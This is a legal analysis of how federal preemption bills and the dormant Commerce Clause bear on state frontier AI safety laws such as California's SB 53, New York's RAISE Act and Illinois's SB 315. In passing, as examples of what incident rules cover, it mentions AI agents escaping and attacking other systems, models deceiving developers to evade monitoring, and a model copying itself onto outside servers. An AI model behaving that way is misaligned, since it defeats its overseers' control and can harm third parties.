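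A court could give effect to both the clause and the exemption by distinguishing rules about results from rules about methods. The self-harm rule limits how the product behaves in use and lets the company meet that limit by any means. A law that banned chatbots unless their developers had removed certain material from the training data would dictate a method, and would look much more like California's meat ban. Under this distinction, the self-harm rule should survive even though one company can meet it only by retraining. Bullock, however, expects a rule to be preempted if companies can realistically satisfy it only by changing development.

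The outcome could also depend on whether the retrained version counts as a new model. The definition covers work on a model before "its" deployment, and this model is already on sale, so retraining falls within the definition only if it produces a new model. The defendant's role could also change the outcome. A small counseling app that licenses a model from OpenAI cannot retrain it, so for the app the rule governs which product to offer. The same statute could therefore be preempted against OpenAI but enforceable against its customer.

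### What "generally applicable" would exempt

Nearly every preemption proposal exempts generally applicable laws. Bullock (2025) explains in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* that, at a minimum, the phrase describes laws that do not single out AI, so ordinary negligence law qualifies and SB 53 does not. Experts disagree about almost every law between those two examples, and Bullock's organization, the Institute for Law & AI, found no case law that does much to clarify how the phrase would apply to AI.

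Tennessee's ELVIS Act is hard to classify as a general law or an AI law. It protects people against unauthorized copies of their voices made with any technology, but legislators passed it in 2024 because AI had made convincing copies easy. It also imposes liability for distributing software whose main purpose is to make such copies. A musician suing an advertiser over an imitation would have a strong argument that the law is general, but that argument would be harder to make in a suit against the maker of a voice-cloning model.

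The Federal Arbitration Act is a useful comparison because it lets states apply general contract rules to arbitration agreements but forbids them to single those agreements out. In *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark* (2017), Kentucky's highest court had required a power of attorney to say specifically that the holder could give up the right to a jury trial. The rule was not limited to arbitration, but the Supreme Court held it preempted because it targeted the defining feature of an arbitration agreement. A judge who applied the same reasoning to AI would not uphold a statute merely because it avoids the term "artificial intelligence". A rule for "any program trained on more than a trillion words", for example, could be preempted because it would burden hardly anyone except AI developers.

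A law can also burden AI developers heavily without being aimed at them. If a state made every software company liable for physical injuries, most of the resulting suits might be against chatbot makers. The exemption should still cover that law, because the size of the burden depends on who causes injuries. The June draft separately preserves common-law remedies, including product liability claims, so the pending lawsuits against OpenAI over injuries to users would not depend on how courts defined the phrase.

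### The July bill's list of subjects

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption clause after seven weeks of comments, according to a press release collected by Capitol Releases. On July 23, they and four colleagues introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. Section 9 drops the broad category of "development" and lists three subjects on which states may not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reports. It exempts generally applicable laws, state procurement rules, most rules for companies that use AI, and laws protecting minors.

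The self-harm rule would easily survive this clause, because it concerns none of the three subjects. SB 53's protection for whistleblowers would probably survive too. The main duties in all three frontier laws do fall under those subjects, but the word "new" makes it unclear whether the clause would preempt them. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says the bill would take precedence over "new state laws". On that reading, SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws would remain in force because they came first. A developer would argue that "new" means any obligation beyond the federal ones, and would point out that Section 9 forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such laws.

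If the developer were right, California might have to stop enforcing its framework duty months before the federal duty began. Large developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks, but Section 9 sets no later starting date for preemption.

Section 9 also does not list direct limits on what a model may do, or a state's power to order a shutdown. When Congress defines what it preempts, courts often infer that it meant to leave other state laws alone, as the Supreme Court did in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), a case about cigarette warnings. The Court later clarified that, despite this inference, a state law can still be preempted if it conflicts with federal law. The bill lets the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model, and says this is the only way for federal officials to do so on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That restriction does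 not mention the states, but a company could still argue that a state shutdown order conflicted with the secretary's decision to let the model operate.

States have the better argument that they could require catastrophic-risk disclosures for models below the bill's threshold of 10^26 training operations. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, so a disclosure about a smaller model would fall outside the preempted subject. A developer might respond that Section 9 refers simply to "an AI model" and therefore preempts state disclosure rules for smaller models too, even though no federal disclosure duty covers them. The question matters for the many 2026 Claude models that Anthropic says it trained with less computing than the threshold.

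A separate provision of the bill displaces some state damages claims by making federally licensed verifiers immune from suit over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model they assessed. The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. If a verifier carelessly approved a model that later disabled a hospital's computers in a billion-dollar attack, the hospital could not recover its repair costs from the verifier, though the immunity would not protect the developer.

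### The December bills and the difference between a minimum and a ceiling

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were still working in September on a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a clause overriding state AI laws. By early December, the leading proposals had dropped that kind of preemption. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without preempting stronger state laws.

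| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Duration or status |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most laws regulating AI models and systems | Ten years, later cut to five; removed by the Senate |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" model development | Three years; discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | "New" duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | No end date; introduced |
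| Revised FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, December 2026 | No stronger state laws | Proposed |

The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, and the name "FRONTIER Act" alone does not identify which version is meant. The MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet federal safety standards, though most of its measures would start only after 18 months. It is a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, Maloy. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

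A federal floor overrides weaker state rules but lets states require more, while a ceiling prevents them from requiring more. The June draft set a 15-day deadline for most incident reports. If that deadline were a ceiling, it would replace New York's 72-hour deadline, and a developer that discovered a theft of model weights on June 1 would have until June 16 to report it. If it were a floor, New York's deadline would stay in force, and the developer would still have to tell the state by June 4 if New York law required a report.

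A ceiling can still give the public more protection than some state laws do. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the June draft, unlike SB 53, covered a loss of control even if it harmed no one. The draft could therefore have covered an AI agent that escaped and attacked another company's computers. But it left out models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, which New York's law covers. The July bill included both.

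Even a federal minimum standard can conflict with a stricter state law. For example, a state might require a company to publish a test result that a valid federal rule requires it to keep secret. Whether the state's rule is "stronger" would also be debatable, since it would provide more transparency but less security.

Federal approval could also create a conflict. If the Commerce Department approved a model under a law like the MONITOR Act and New York prohibited its release, the developer could compare the ban to Newton's drone ordinance. A clause that clearly preserved stricter state release rules would help the state, because approval would then mean only that the developer had satisfied federal law.

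A savings clause may not be enough to protect a state law from preemption. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal rules had let carmakers choose among airbags, automatic seatbelts and other devices while they phased in the new protection. Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda and sued over its lack of an airbag. The federal statute preserved common-law liability, but the Supreme Court held 5–4 that her claim conflicted with the government's deliberate decision to allow a mix of devices. If an AI regulator let developers choose between two kinds of safety test so that it could compare them, a state that required one kind for every model could face the same objection. A clause preserving all stricter state laws would protect the state better than the clause in *Geier*, which covered only common-law liability.

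### Uniform rules or state authority

The history of other technologies partly supports both sides. In the late 1980s, food companies facing the prospect of different nutrition labels in different states asked Congress for a single standard, which state officials feared would be weak. Congress wrote demanding rules that states could enforce but not change, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins. The June draft copied part of that bargain by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal duties. Congress has occasionally allowed two standards, as when it let California keep its own rules on car emissions.

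Congress moved faster against Vermont, which in 2014 required labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect in 2016, President Obama signed a statute that replaced it with a much weaker federal standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that preempting an outlier state's law makes sense when the law is flawed and likely to become the national standard in practice. The frontier AI laws do not fit that description well, because they closely resemble one another and the June draft adopted independent audits, the main feature that sets Illinois's law apart.

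The best argument for federal rules is that a federal agency could oversee developers and their auditors more competently. Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards but, as Bullock notes, gives no agency explicit power to write them. Developers also pay their own auditors, which rewards leniency. The Commerce Department could license auditors, set minimum requirements and revoke licenses. It could also require more than xAI's short, general safety framework, which Bullock believes satisfies SB 53. But a federal minimum would provide the same benefits without displacing state law. The case for a federal ceiling, which would bar stricter state rules, depends on how much conflicting state rules would cost developers, and the three existing laws conflict very little.

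The states' strongest argument is that Congress may not keep up. In *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, Public Citizen objected that the June draft would leave oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful AI protections. Bullock supports a federal framework but considers the draft harmful on balance, mainly because it would block state laws that legislators might pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as the risks become clearer. With electricity, cities regulated first, states took over much of the work from 1907, and Congress took control of interstate wholesale sales only in 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on them.

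A three-year limit on preemption would partly address objections to it. Trahan's office argues that the limit would force Congress to return to the subject. If Congress let the clause expire, the states might not have to pass their laws again. In *In re Rahrer* (1891), the Supreme Court held that Kansas could enforce its existing liquor ban against imported liquor, without re-enacting it, once Congress had removed a constitutional obstacle.

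## May a state regulate developers based in another state?

New York and Illinois have imposed safety duties on companies, most of which are based in California. Until Congress legislates, the dormant Commerce Clause is the main constitutional limit on how far those duties can reach. President Trump's order named it as a possible ground for federal suits against state AI laws. Under the clause, courts ask whether a state law discriminates against out-of-state business, controls business done wholly in other states, or places a burden on interstate commerce that clearly exceeds the law's local benefits.

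*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) makes the best-known argument that state laws on model development fail these tests. Perault and Ramaswamy both work for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that has invested in AI companies, including OpenAI and xAI, and would gain financially if states regulated those companies less.

### Discrimination against out-of-state companies

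Courts almost always strike down a state law that discriminates against competitors from other states, unless the state can show that it had no neutral way to achieve a legitimate purpose.

A law can discriminate through its effects even if its text treats everyone alike. North Carolina once required closed crates of apples to carry the federal grade or no grade at all. Washington State's growers had spent years promoting their state's stricter grading system, and the rule barred them from printing those grades on crates bound for North Carolina. In *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977), the Supreme Court struck down the rule because it took away an advantage the Washington growers had earned while leaving local growers unaffected.

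The RAISE Act and SB 315 do nothing similar. A developer in Manhattan would owe New York the same reports as one in San Francisco. Nearly all the companies that bear the cost are outside New York, but that does not prove discrimination. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Court upheld a Maryland law that barred oil refiners from running gas stations in the state, even though it affected only out-of-state refiners. Maryland had no local refiners to favor, and New York similarly has no leading frontier developer to protect.

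Perault and Ramaswamy accept that few state AI bills openly discriminate against out-of-state companies. This is a problem for the federal government because the core of its commerce argument seems to require discrimination, as Jed Stiglitz of Cornell's Center for Law and AI said in Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025). A small change to New York's law could make it discriminatory, such as a discount on developers' oversight charges for companies headquartered in the state.

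### Control of business in other states

The second test grew out of cases about state laws that controlled prices across state lines. In the 1930s New York set a minimum price for milk and barred dealers from selling milk they had bought for less in Vermont. Connecticut later made brewers promise that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in neighboring states, which discouraged them from discounting in those states. The Supreme Court struck down both laws, in *Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig* (1935) and *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989). In *Healy*, it said that a state may not apply its statutes to commerce wholly outside its borders, even if that commerce affects the state.

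Pork producers tried to turn that statement into a general rule in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). Proposition 12, which California voters approved in 2018, bans the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to lie down or turn around in, or from their offspring, wherever the farm is. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork but raise hardly any pigs, according to the producers' petition to the Court, quoted in The New Republic's *Neil Gorsuch’s Ruling Against the Pork Industry Contained a Telling Confession*. Almost the whole cost therefore fell on farmers in other states. The producers estimated that costs would rise 9.2 percent, and that the industry would pay $290 million to $348 million, according to Perault and Ramaswamy.

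The producers conceded that Proposition 12 treated California farmers the same way as farmers elsewhere, but they asked for an "almost per se" rule against any state law that in practice controls commerce in other states. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) explains that all nine justices refused. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the old price cases had condemned deliberate attempts to take away other states' competitive advantages. The producers' rule would have cast doubt on the many ordinary state laws that change what people do in other states.

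California's Proposition 12 set conditions on pork sold in the state, and farmers had to meet them even in Iowa. New York's law works in much the same way, since a developer whose models people use in New York has to meet the state's conditions even in San Francisco.

### The drug price cases

Some courts still strike down state laws for regulating transactions outside the state, most often in disputes over generic drugs. Manufacturers usually sell these drugs to national wholesalers, which resell them to pharmacies. A state that wants to stop sudden price increases might therefore regulate the manufacturer's sale to the wholesaler, which usually happens outside the state.

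In *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Frosh* (2018), the Fourth Circuit struck down a Maryland law that regulated drug prices in out-of-state sales, over a dissent from Judge James Wynn. Minnesota passed a similar law and lost in the Eighth Circuit in *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025). The state conceded that it could penalize a Colorado manufacturer for selling to a New Jersey distributor above Minnesota's price limit if the drugs later reached Minnesota. Judge Jonathan Kobes wrote that *Ross* had left the older price cases standing, and that a challenger need not prove discrimination when a state controls the price of sales wholly outside its borders. The court refused to rehear the case that August, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Denies Rehearing of Minnesota Drug Price Law Pause* (2025).

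Chief Judge Virginia Kendall of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois disagreed with *Ellison* three months later. In *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Raoul* (2025), she refused to block an Illinois law much like Minnesota's and called *Ellison* "a misreading of *Ross*". In her view, the Supreme Court had objected to protectionism in the price cases, and Illinois was not protecting anyone's business. She left open whether the law might fail Pike balancing or violate another part of the Constitution, such as the Due Process Clause.

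Appeals courts covering Illinois and New York have taken up the dispute. The manufacturers appealed Kendall's ruling to the Seventh Circuit, and Georgetown Law's litigation tracker, *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Raoul*, listed no decision by late August 2026. The Second Circuit heard argument in May over Connecticut's cap on drug prices (Steele, 2026, *Conn. Drug Price Law Still Allows Hikes, 2nd Circ. Told*). The court had already refused to suspend the cap during the appeal, according to Georgetown Law's *Healthcare Distribution Alliance v. Boughton et al*.

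Even a broad ruling for the drug companies might not help a frontier developer, because the RAISE Act sets no prices and most developers deal directly with New Yorkers through their own apps. The closest parallel to the Minnesota case would be a San Francisco developer that licenses a model to a Texas company, which builds it into a product for sale in New York. The developer could argue that New York was regulating it because of another company's sale. But the act would not control any term of the license, whereas Minnesota's law controlled the price of a sale between Colorado and New Jersey.

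New York could also give up that part of its reach if a court seemed troubled by it. Connecticut told the trial judge that its cap does not cover a wholesaler's sale if ownership of the drug passes outside the state, according to Healthcare Distribution Alliance's *Plaintiff's Supplemental Memorandum re Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

Illinois faces a more difficult precedent in *Legato Vapors v. Cook* (2017), where the Seventh Circuit struck down Indiana's rules on how out-of-state makers of e-cigarette liquid designed and cleaned their factories and what kind of security firm they hired. SB 315 similarly makes a California company hire an outside auditor to examine its operations. Kendall thought *Ross* had undermined *Legato*, and that seems right, since Proposition 12 controlled the size of pens in Iowa about as directly as Indiana controlled the design of factories. But a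 trial judge cannot overrule the Seventh Circuit, so a developer could still rely on *Legato* until that court or the Supreme Court rejects it.

### The link between a model and the state

A state law is most vulnerable to legal challenge when it reaches a company with no connection to the state. California banned certain deals in which brand-name drugmakers pay rivals to delay generic drugs. A federal judge barred the state from enforcing the ban where the parties, the agreement and the drug sales all had no connection with California, according to White & Case's *Dreamin’ of entering a patent settlement agreement in California*. In May 2026, California asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the ruling, warning that it could endanger many other state laws, according to Law360's *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Bonta*.

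New York's RAISE Act covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. A model is probably covered if engineers in a Manhattan office worked on it before its release. A model built and used only in California and Texas is not covered. If it escaped from a test in Texas, its developer would not have to report the escape to New York unless the model copied itself onto a server in New York and began operating there.

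When a statute is unclear about its reach, Illinois courts also presume that it does not apply outside the state. The Illinois Supreme Court applied this presumption in *Avery v. State Farm* (2005) and confined the consumer fraud act to transactions that occur "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. A developer could therefore argue that SB 315 does not cover safety decisions made in San Francisco. The attorney general would answer that the company offers its model to people in Chicago, and that the duties are conditions on doing so.

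xAI tried a broader version of the territorial argument against Colorado's AI act. It complained that the act covered any system that affected even one Colorado resident, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Colorado replaced the act before a court ruled on the claim.

### Can a developer comply for one state only?

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argued to a House subcommittee that AI models differ from pork because companies cannot make a separate version for each state (*Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, 2025). A farmer can keep some pigs in larger pens for the California market and leave the rest of the farm alone. A model trained under one state's rules, however, will differ from one trained under another's, and Frazier argues that no company can afford fifty training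 runs that each last for months. In his view, a rule in California or New York would therefore determine what people in Ohio can use, even though they cannot vote in either state.

Frazier is right about rules that control training. If Illinois required developers to remove certain virology papers from their training data and Texas required them to keep the same papers, no single model could comply with both laws. The Supreme Court faced a similar conflict in *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959). Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards while Arkansas required straight ones, so truckers could not lawfully drive the same trailer through both states without changing its mudguards. The Court struck down the Illinois rule, although the state had defended it as a safety measure. The Congressional Research Service notes that the justices did not explain in *Ross* how judges should handle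 conflicting state requirements.

Current frontier laws do not control training in this way. A developer can publish a framework, report an incident and pay an auditor without retraining its model. It may have to change its practices to keep the promises in its framework, but it wrote those promises itself. Frazier also told the subcommittee that states should be free to require disclosures "in particular contexts", but he meant rules about how people use AI and would leave regulating the development of frontier models to Congress.

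Companies can also vary what they offer by location after a model is trained. Sports betting apps check which state a customer is in, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month in 2023 during a privacy dispute. A developer that objects to New York's duties could refuse customers there. That would be expensive, but Gorsuch listed leaving California among the pork producers' options, even though the state made up 13 percent of their national market.

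In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld a Vermont disclosure law that required labels on light bulbs containing mercury. Manufacturers had objected that they could not separate the bulbs bound for Vermont and would have to label every bulb in the country. The court rejected this objection because the effect in other states came from how the manufacturers themselves made and distributed bulbs. New York could make the same argument if a developer objected that a safety framework published on its website reaches readers in every state.

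Developers of open-weight models have a better argument, because anyone can download the published weights and run the model on their own computers. Perault and Ramaswamy point out that a developer could forbid use in New York and still face liability there, because such a ban is easy to evade. A developer in that position could cite *American Booksellers Foundation v. Dean* (2003), in which the Second Circuit struck down a Vermont law against posting sexual material harmful to minors online. A website owner in another state had no way to keep Vermonters out, so Vermont was in effect regulating the whole internet. *Ross* has weakened that reasoning, but an open-weight developer that had honestly tried to stay out of New York, unlike a company that welcomes users there, would still have one of the stronger challenges to the RAISE Act.

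### Weighing the burden against the benefit

Pike balancing comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a dispute over cantaloupes. Bruce Church, Inc., grew high-quality melons in Arizona and packed them at its plant in California. Arizona ordered the company to pack them in Arizona, so that the boxes would show that the melons came from there and improve the reputation of the state's growers. Complying would have required the company to build a $200,000 packing plant. The Supreme Court held that this burden clearly exceeded such a slight benefit.

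The pork producers argued that Proposition 12 also failed this test. The justices disagreed about whether the producers had alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce and whether a court could weigh that burden against the law's benefits.

| Justices in *Ross* | Did the producers allege a substantial burden? | Could a court weigh it against the benefits? | Result favored |
|---|---|---|---|
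| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Uphold the law |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Uphold the law |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes, in some cases | Uphold the law |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send the case back for balancing |

Five justices thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden, and six thought courts could still use Pike balancing. California won anyway, because only four justices held both views. (Perault and Ramaswamy write that those four would have invalidated the law, but they would only have told the lower court to apply the test.)

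Justice Amy Coney Barrett's position leaves some room for a challenge to an AI law. She thought judges could not weigh dollars against Californians' moral objection to cruelty. Justice Antonin Scalia once compared this kind of balancing to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". The benefit of preventing deaths and property damage is easier to measure, so she might be willing to weigh it against the costs in a case about the RAISE Act. She might also conclude that judges are no better at weighing a small chance of a disaster.

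Perault and Ramaswamy argue that state AI laws impose heavy burdens and have doubtful benefits. Startups would spend scarce money on paperwork, and developers might neglect everyday safety problems while they assess remote catastrophes. Many AI products are free, so AI companies, unlike farmers, cannot simply raise prices to cover the cost. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study that found Europe's privacy law cut small companies' profits by 12 percent and large companies' by less than 5 percent. They also doubt that protocols and audits make anyone safer, since a malicious developer could complete the procedures and still release something harmful.

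They wrote in September 2025 about bills that included an early version of the RAISE Act, and some of their objections do not apply to the final law. Its revenue threshold exempts nearly every startup from most of the duties. The earlier version could have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, while the final act relies on the company's own framework.

*Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock 2025) calls the commerce argument "legally meritless" as applied to the best-known state laws. Bullock argues that whether safety procedures work is a policy judgment, which New York's legislature has made. He adds that the Court in *Pike* expressly distinguished Arizona's packing order from safety laws, where it had long accepted local regulation. Bullock is probably right about the result, but he reads *Ross* as nearly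 limiting the doctrine to deliberate discrimination, a reading six justices would not accept. *Bibb* also shows that a safety purpose does not always make a law constitutional.

### An audit and an uncertain catastrophe

A judge would have to do a calculation like this one, in which every figure except Illinois's share of the population is invented. Suppose six developers each have just over $500 million in annual revenue, and each pays $2 million a year, or about 0.4 percent of its revenue, for the audit that Illinois requires. The audits cost $12 million in total. Illinois has roughly 4 percent of the country's people, so if the companies spread the cost evenly over their American customers, about 96 percent of it falls on people outside the state. That alone does not make the law invalid. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California program that raised raisin prices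 mainly for buyers outside California.

The benefit is a lower chance of a catastrophe. Its expected value is the damage a catastrophe would do, multiplied by the reduction in the yearly probability of one. Since *Pike* refers to "local benefits", the table also gives Illinois's 4 percent share.

| Damage from a catastrophe | Reduction in yearly probability | Expected national benefit | Illinois's share | Compared with the $12 million cost |
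|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | From 1% to 0.5% | $5 million | $200,000 | Cost is 60 times the local benefit |
| $100 billion | From 1% to 0.5% | $500 million | $20 million | Local benefit exceeds cost |
| $100 billion | From 1% to 0.99% | $10 million | $400,000 | Cost is 30 times the local benefit |

Every row assumes the same audit at the same price, but the law looks wasteful in two rows and worthwhile in the third. A judge could not tell from experience which row is correct. On the more optimistic estimate of what audits achieve, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe is about 90 percent without audits and 95 percent with them, so ten years without a catastrophe would be almost useless as evidence.

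Which costs and benefits a judge counts matters as much as the probabilities. Counting costs nationwide but benefits only in Illinois favors the developer. The state would object that a cyberattack on a national payment system harms people in Chicago too. The developer would reply that California and New York already require safety frameworks, so the judge should count only the extra safety that Illinois adds. But the extra cost is also smaller, because the company has already written its framework.

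A judge might never reach these calculations, because the developer must first show a substantial burden on interstate commerce. A burden of 0.4 percent of revenue is weak evidence of that, since four justices were not persuaded by an alleged 9.2 percent increase in the cost of pork. If the judge did reach the balancing stage, the developer would have to prove that the burden was clearly excessive, so missing evidence would usually help the state.

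a16z's own lawyers see the difficulty. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *The Evidence Gap*, concede that judges "almost never have the data" to balance well, and ask whether even $3 or $4 of cost for each dollar of benefit would be "clearly excessive". They want legislatures and federal agencies to produce better estimates. Better estimates would help with compliance costs, which companies can record, but much less with the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

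Frazier has proposed a test that would avoid the weighing. Under the "obstruction doctrine" he describes in the Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine*, judges would ask whether a state law undermines the conditions for a functioning national union. He presents it as a synthesis of existing theories that is open to debate, and a trial judge could not rely on it to disregard *Ross*. His main precedent, *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925), also offers doubtful support for a challenge to a safety law. Washington State had refused to let a man run a bus line between Seattle and Portland because existing services were adequate. Justice Louis Brandeis held that the state could not shut out a competitor in interstate travel, but he distinguished that refusal from regulation meant to keep the roads safe.

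## What changes when most developers sit in the regulating state?

New York and Illinois can regulate most frontier developers only because those companies have customers there. California has a second basis, because many of the developers' executives and safety staff work in the state. When OpenAI's managers meet in San Francisco to decide whether a model is ready for release, California can regulate that decision as local conduct, even though people in Ohio and Maine will use the model.

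### Conduct inside the state

A state's authority is strongest over people and property in its own territory. A rule about conduct elsewhere can conflict with the law there, and it may bind people who have no other dealings with the state. A rule about local conduct avoids both problems, even if its effects are nationwide.

The best recent authority for California is the Ninth Circuit's *Flynt v. Bonta* (2025). California licenses cardrooms, where players bet against each other rather than the house. It refuses a license to anyone who owns more than 1 percent of a casino-style gambling business, even one that operates legally in Nevada. Three California cardroom operators argued that the state was controlling their investments in other states. The court answered that California was regulating its own cardrooms, and that a law may have large effects elsewhere when "those effects result from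 the regulation of in-state conduct". The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2026.

A developer still has an argument after *Flynt*. The Ninth Circuit accepts that even a neutral law can burden interstate commerce too heavily if it adds to inconsistent regulation of an "inherently national" activity. Gambling did not qualify because states have long controlled it. Training one model for the whole country more plausibly qualifies, but the developer would also have to show inconsistent rules, and the three state frontier laws conflict very little.

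Unlike other states, a home state may also be tempted to keep the benefits of a local industry for its own residents. In *New England Power v. New Hampshire* (1982), the Supreme Court struck down an order that stopped a company from sending New Hampshire's cheap hydroelectric power out of state. A California rule requiring developers to offer new models to Californian hospitals first would probably fail for the same reason, even though it regulated companies in San Francisco.

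### Raisins and coal

In 1940 nearly all the raisins Americans ate, and almost half the world's crop, came from a single growing zone in California. Packers shipped 90 to 95 percent of the state's raisins to other states and abroad. Prices had been poor for years, so California limited the supply. Growers could sell only 30 percent of their standard raisins through ordinary channels and had to give the rest to a state committee, which held most of it back to steady the market and sent the remainder to by-products and similar uses. When the program took effect, the price growers received rose at once from $45 a ton to $55 or more, and buyers outside California paid most of the increase.

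In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the program, partly because it controlled sales between growers and packers inside California, before anyone shipped the raisins. The Court thought that test was too mechanical to rely on alone, so it also weighed the state's interest against the nation's and concluded that rescuing a major local industry was a proper job for the state.

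California's lawyers would cite *Parker* for SB 53, but the raisin program in that case had federal support that SB 53 lacks. Federal officials had helped draft the program, and a federal lender had put more than $5 million into it. The Court relied on this as evidence that California's policy matched the one Congress had adopted for agriculture. President Trump's 2025 order, by contrast, is hostile to state AI laws in general. But the federal government's lawyers told the Court in *Parker* that the raisin program was unconstitutional, and they lost. The Court looked to the farm legislation that Congress had passed, and Congress has passed nothing on frontier AI that points either way.

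The second precedent is *Commonwealth Edison v. Montana* (1981), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a state coal tax, 6–3. Montana has about a quarter of the country's known coal reserves, and in 1975 it raised its tax on mined coal to as much as 30 percent of the sale price. Up to 90 percent of the coal went to other states, under contracts that passed the tax on to utilities and then to their customers. Four coal producers and eleven out-of-state utilities sued. The tax rate was the same wherever the coal went, and Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that the Commerce Clause does not entitle the people of one state to control how another develops its resources. He also refused to consider whether Montana was exploiting a monopoly, since judges would have had to study the demand for coal and every alternative source of it.

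A developer therefore cannot defeat SB 53 just by showing that most of its customers live outside California. *Commonwealth Edison* helps California less than *Parker* does. It concerned a state tax, which courts judge under a separate test, and the Ninth Circuit has refused to use the tax cases to decide whether a state may regulate private conduct. The Court in *Commonwealth Edison* also rejected the idea that a state law escapes review whenever it applies to a local activity, so California could not win just by showing that the regulated activity takes place in San Francisco.

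### A company that can leave

Unlike a vineyard or a coal seam, an AI developer can move to Texas. The comparison fails here in two ways, which favor different sides.

Montana's highest court had pointed out that only Montana could tax the mining of Montana's coal, because the coal could be mined nowhere else. Several states can claim a connection with the making of one AI model, so a developer faces a risk of overlapping rules that a coal company did not. That risk helps the developer's case, but a developer can also leave the state, while a mine owner cannot move the mine. This makes it harder to portray California as exploiting a national industry that has no way out.

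Developers' ability to leave limits what a state's legislators are willing to do more than what they may lawfully do. Montana's legislators expected to lose some new coal contracts to Wyoming but were confident that buyers could not ignore reserves as large as Montana's and North Dakota's. California's legislators have less reason for confidence. Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* asked how far they could go "before the state's biggest source of tax revenue begins to flee". Elon Musk announced in 2024 that SpaceX would move its headquarters from California to Texas. When Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed in October 2025 not to oppose OpenAI's corporate restructuring, he said the company had committed to staying in California, which suggests that a move was a real possibility.

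A developer that left California would still be subject to SB 53 as long as it kept customers there. California would then be in New York's position, setting conditions on a product that its residents use, as California did with pork in *Ross*. To escape the law entirely, the company would have to stop serving California, which has about 12 percent of the American population, and lose any safety staff who refused to move. California could not prevent the move by ordering developers to keep their safety teams in the state, because that order would be open to the same objection as Arizona's packing order in *Pike*.

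### Headquarters, decisions and servers

Suppose a company has its headquarters and safety team in San Francisco, trains its model in a data center in Texas, and sells access to it in all fifty states. Its engineers in California start the training run, test early versions remotely, and recommend whether to release the finished model.

California has a strong claim to regulate the testing and the release decision, because both happen in San Francisco. Texas can regulate the building, its electricity and the safety of its workers, and could probably regulate the training too, since the computing takes place there. The other 48 states can set conditions on sales to their own residents. These powers overlap, and the Constitution does not require a single state to be in charge of the model.

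A decision made in California brings a company's conduct under a California law only if the law regulates the decision itself. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), Oracle had decided at its California headquarters not to pay certain instructors overtime. The California Supreme Court presumes that state statutes do not apply outside the state, and it held that California's unfair competition law did not cover the instructors' work in other states. The unlawful act was failing to pay overtime for that work, and adopting a mistaken policy at headquarters was not unlawful by itself.

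This presumption matters for SB 53 because its definition of a frontier developer, unlike the coverage terms of New York's act, does not mention any link to the state. In the example, the company writes and applies its safety framework in San Francisco, so a court should readily treat the framework duty as a rule about conduct in California. If SB 53 instead prohibited dangerous training runs, the company could argue that the prohibited act took place in Texas.

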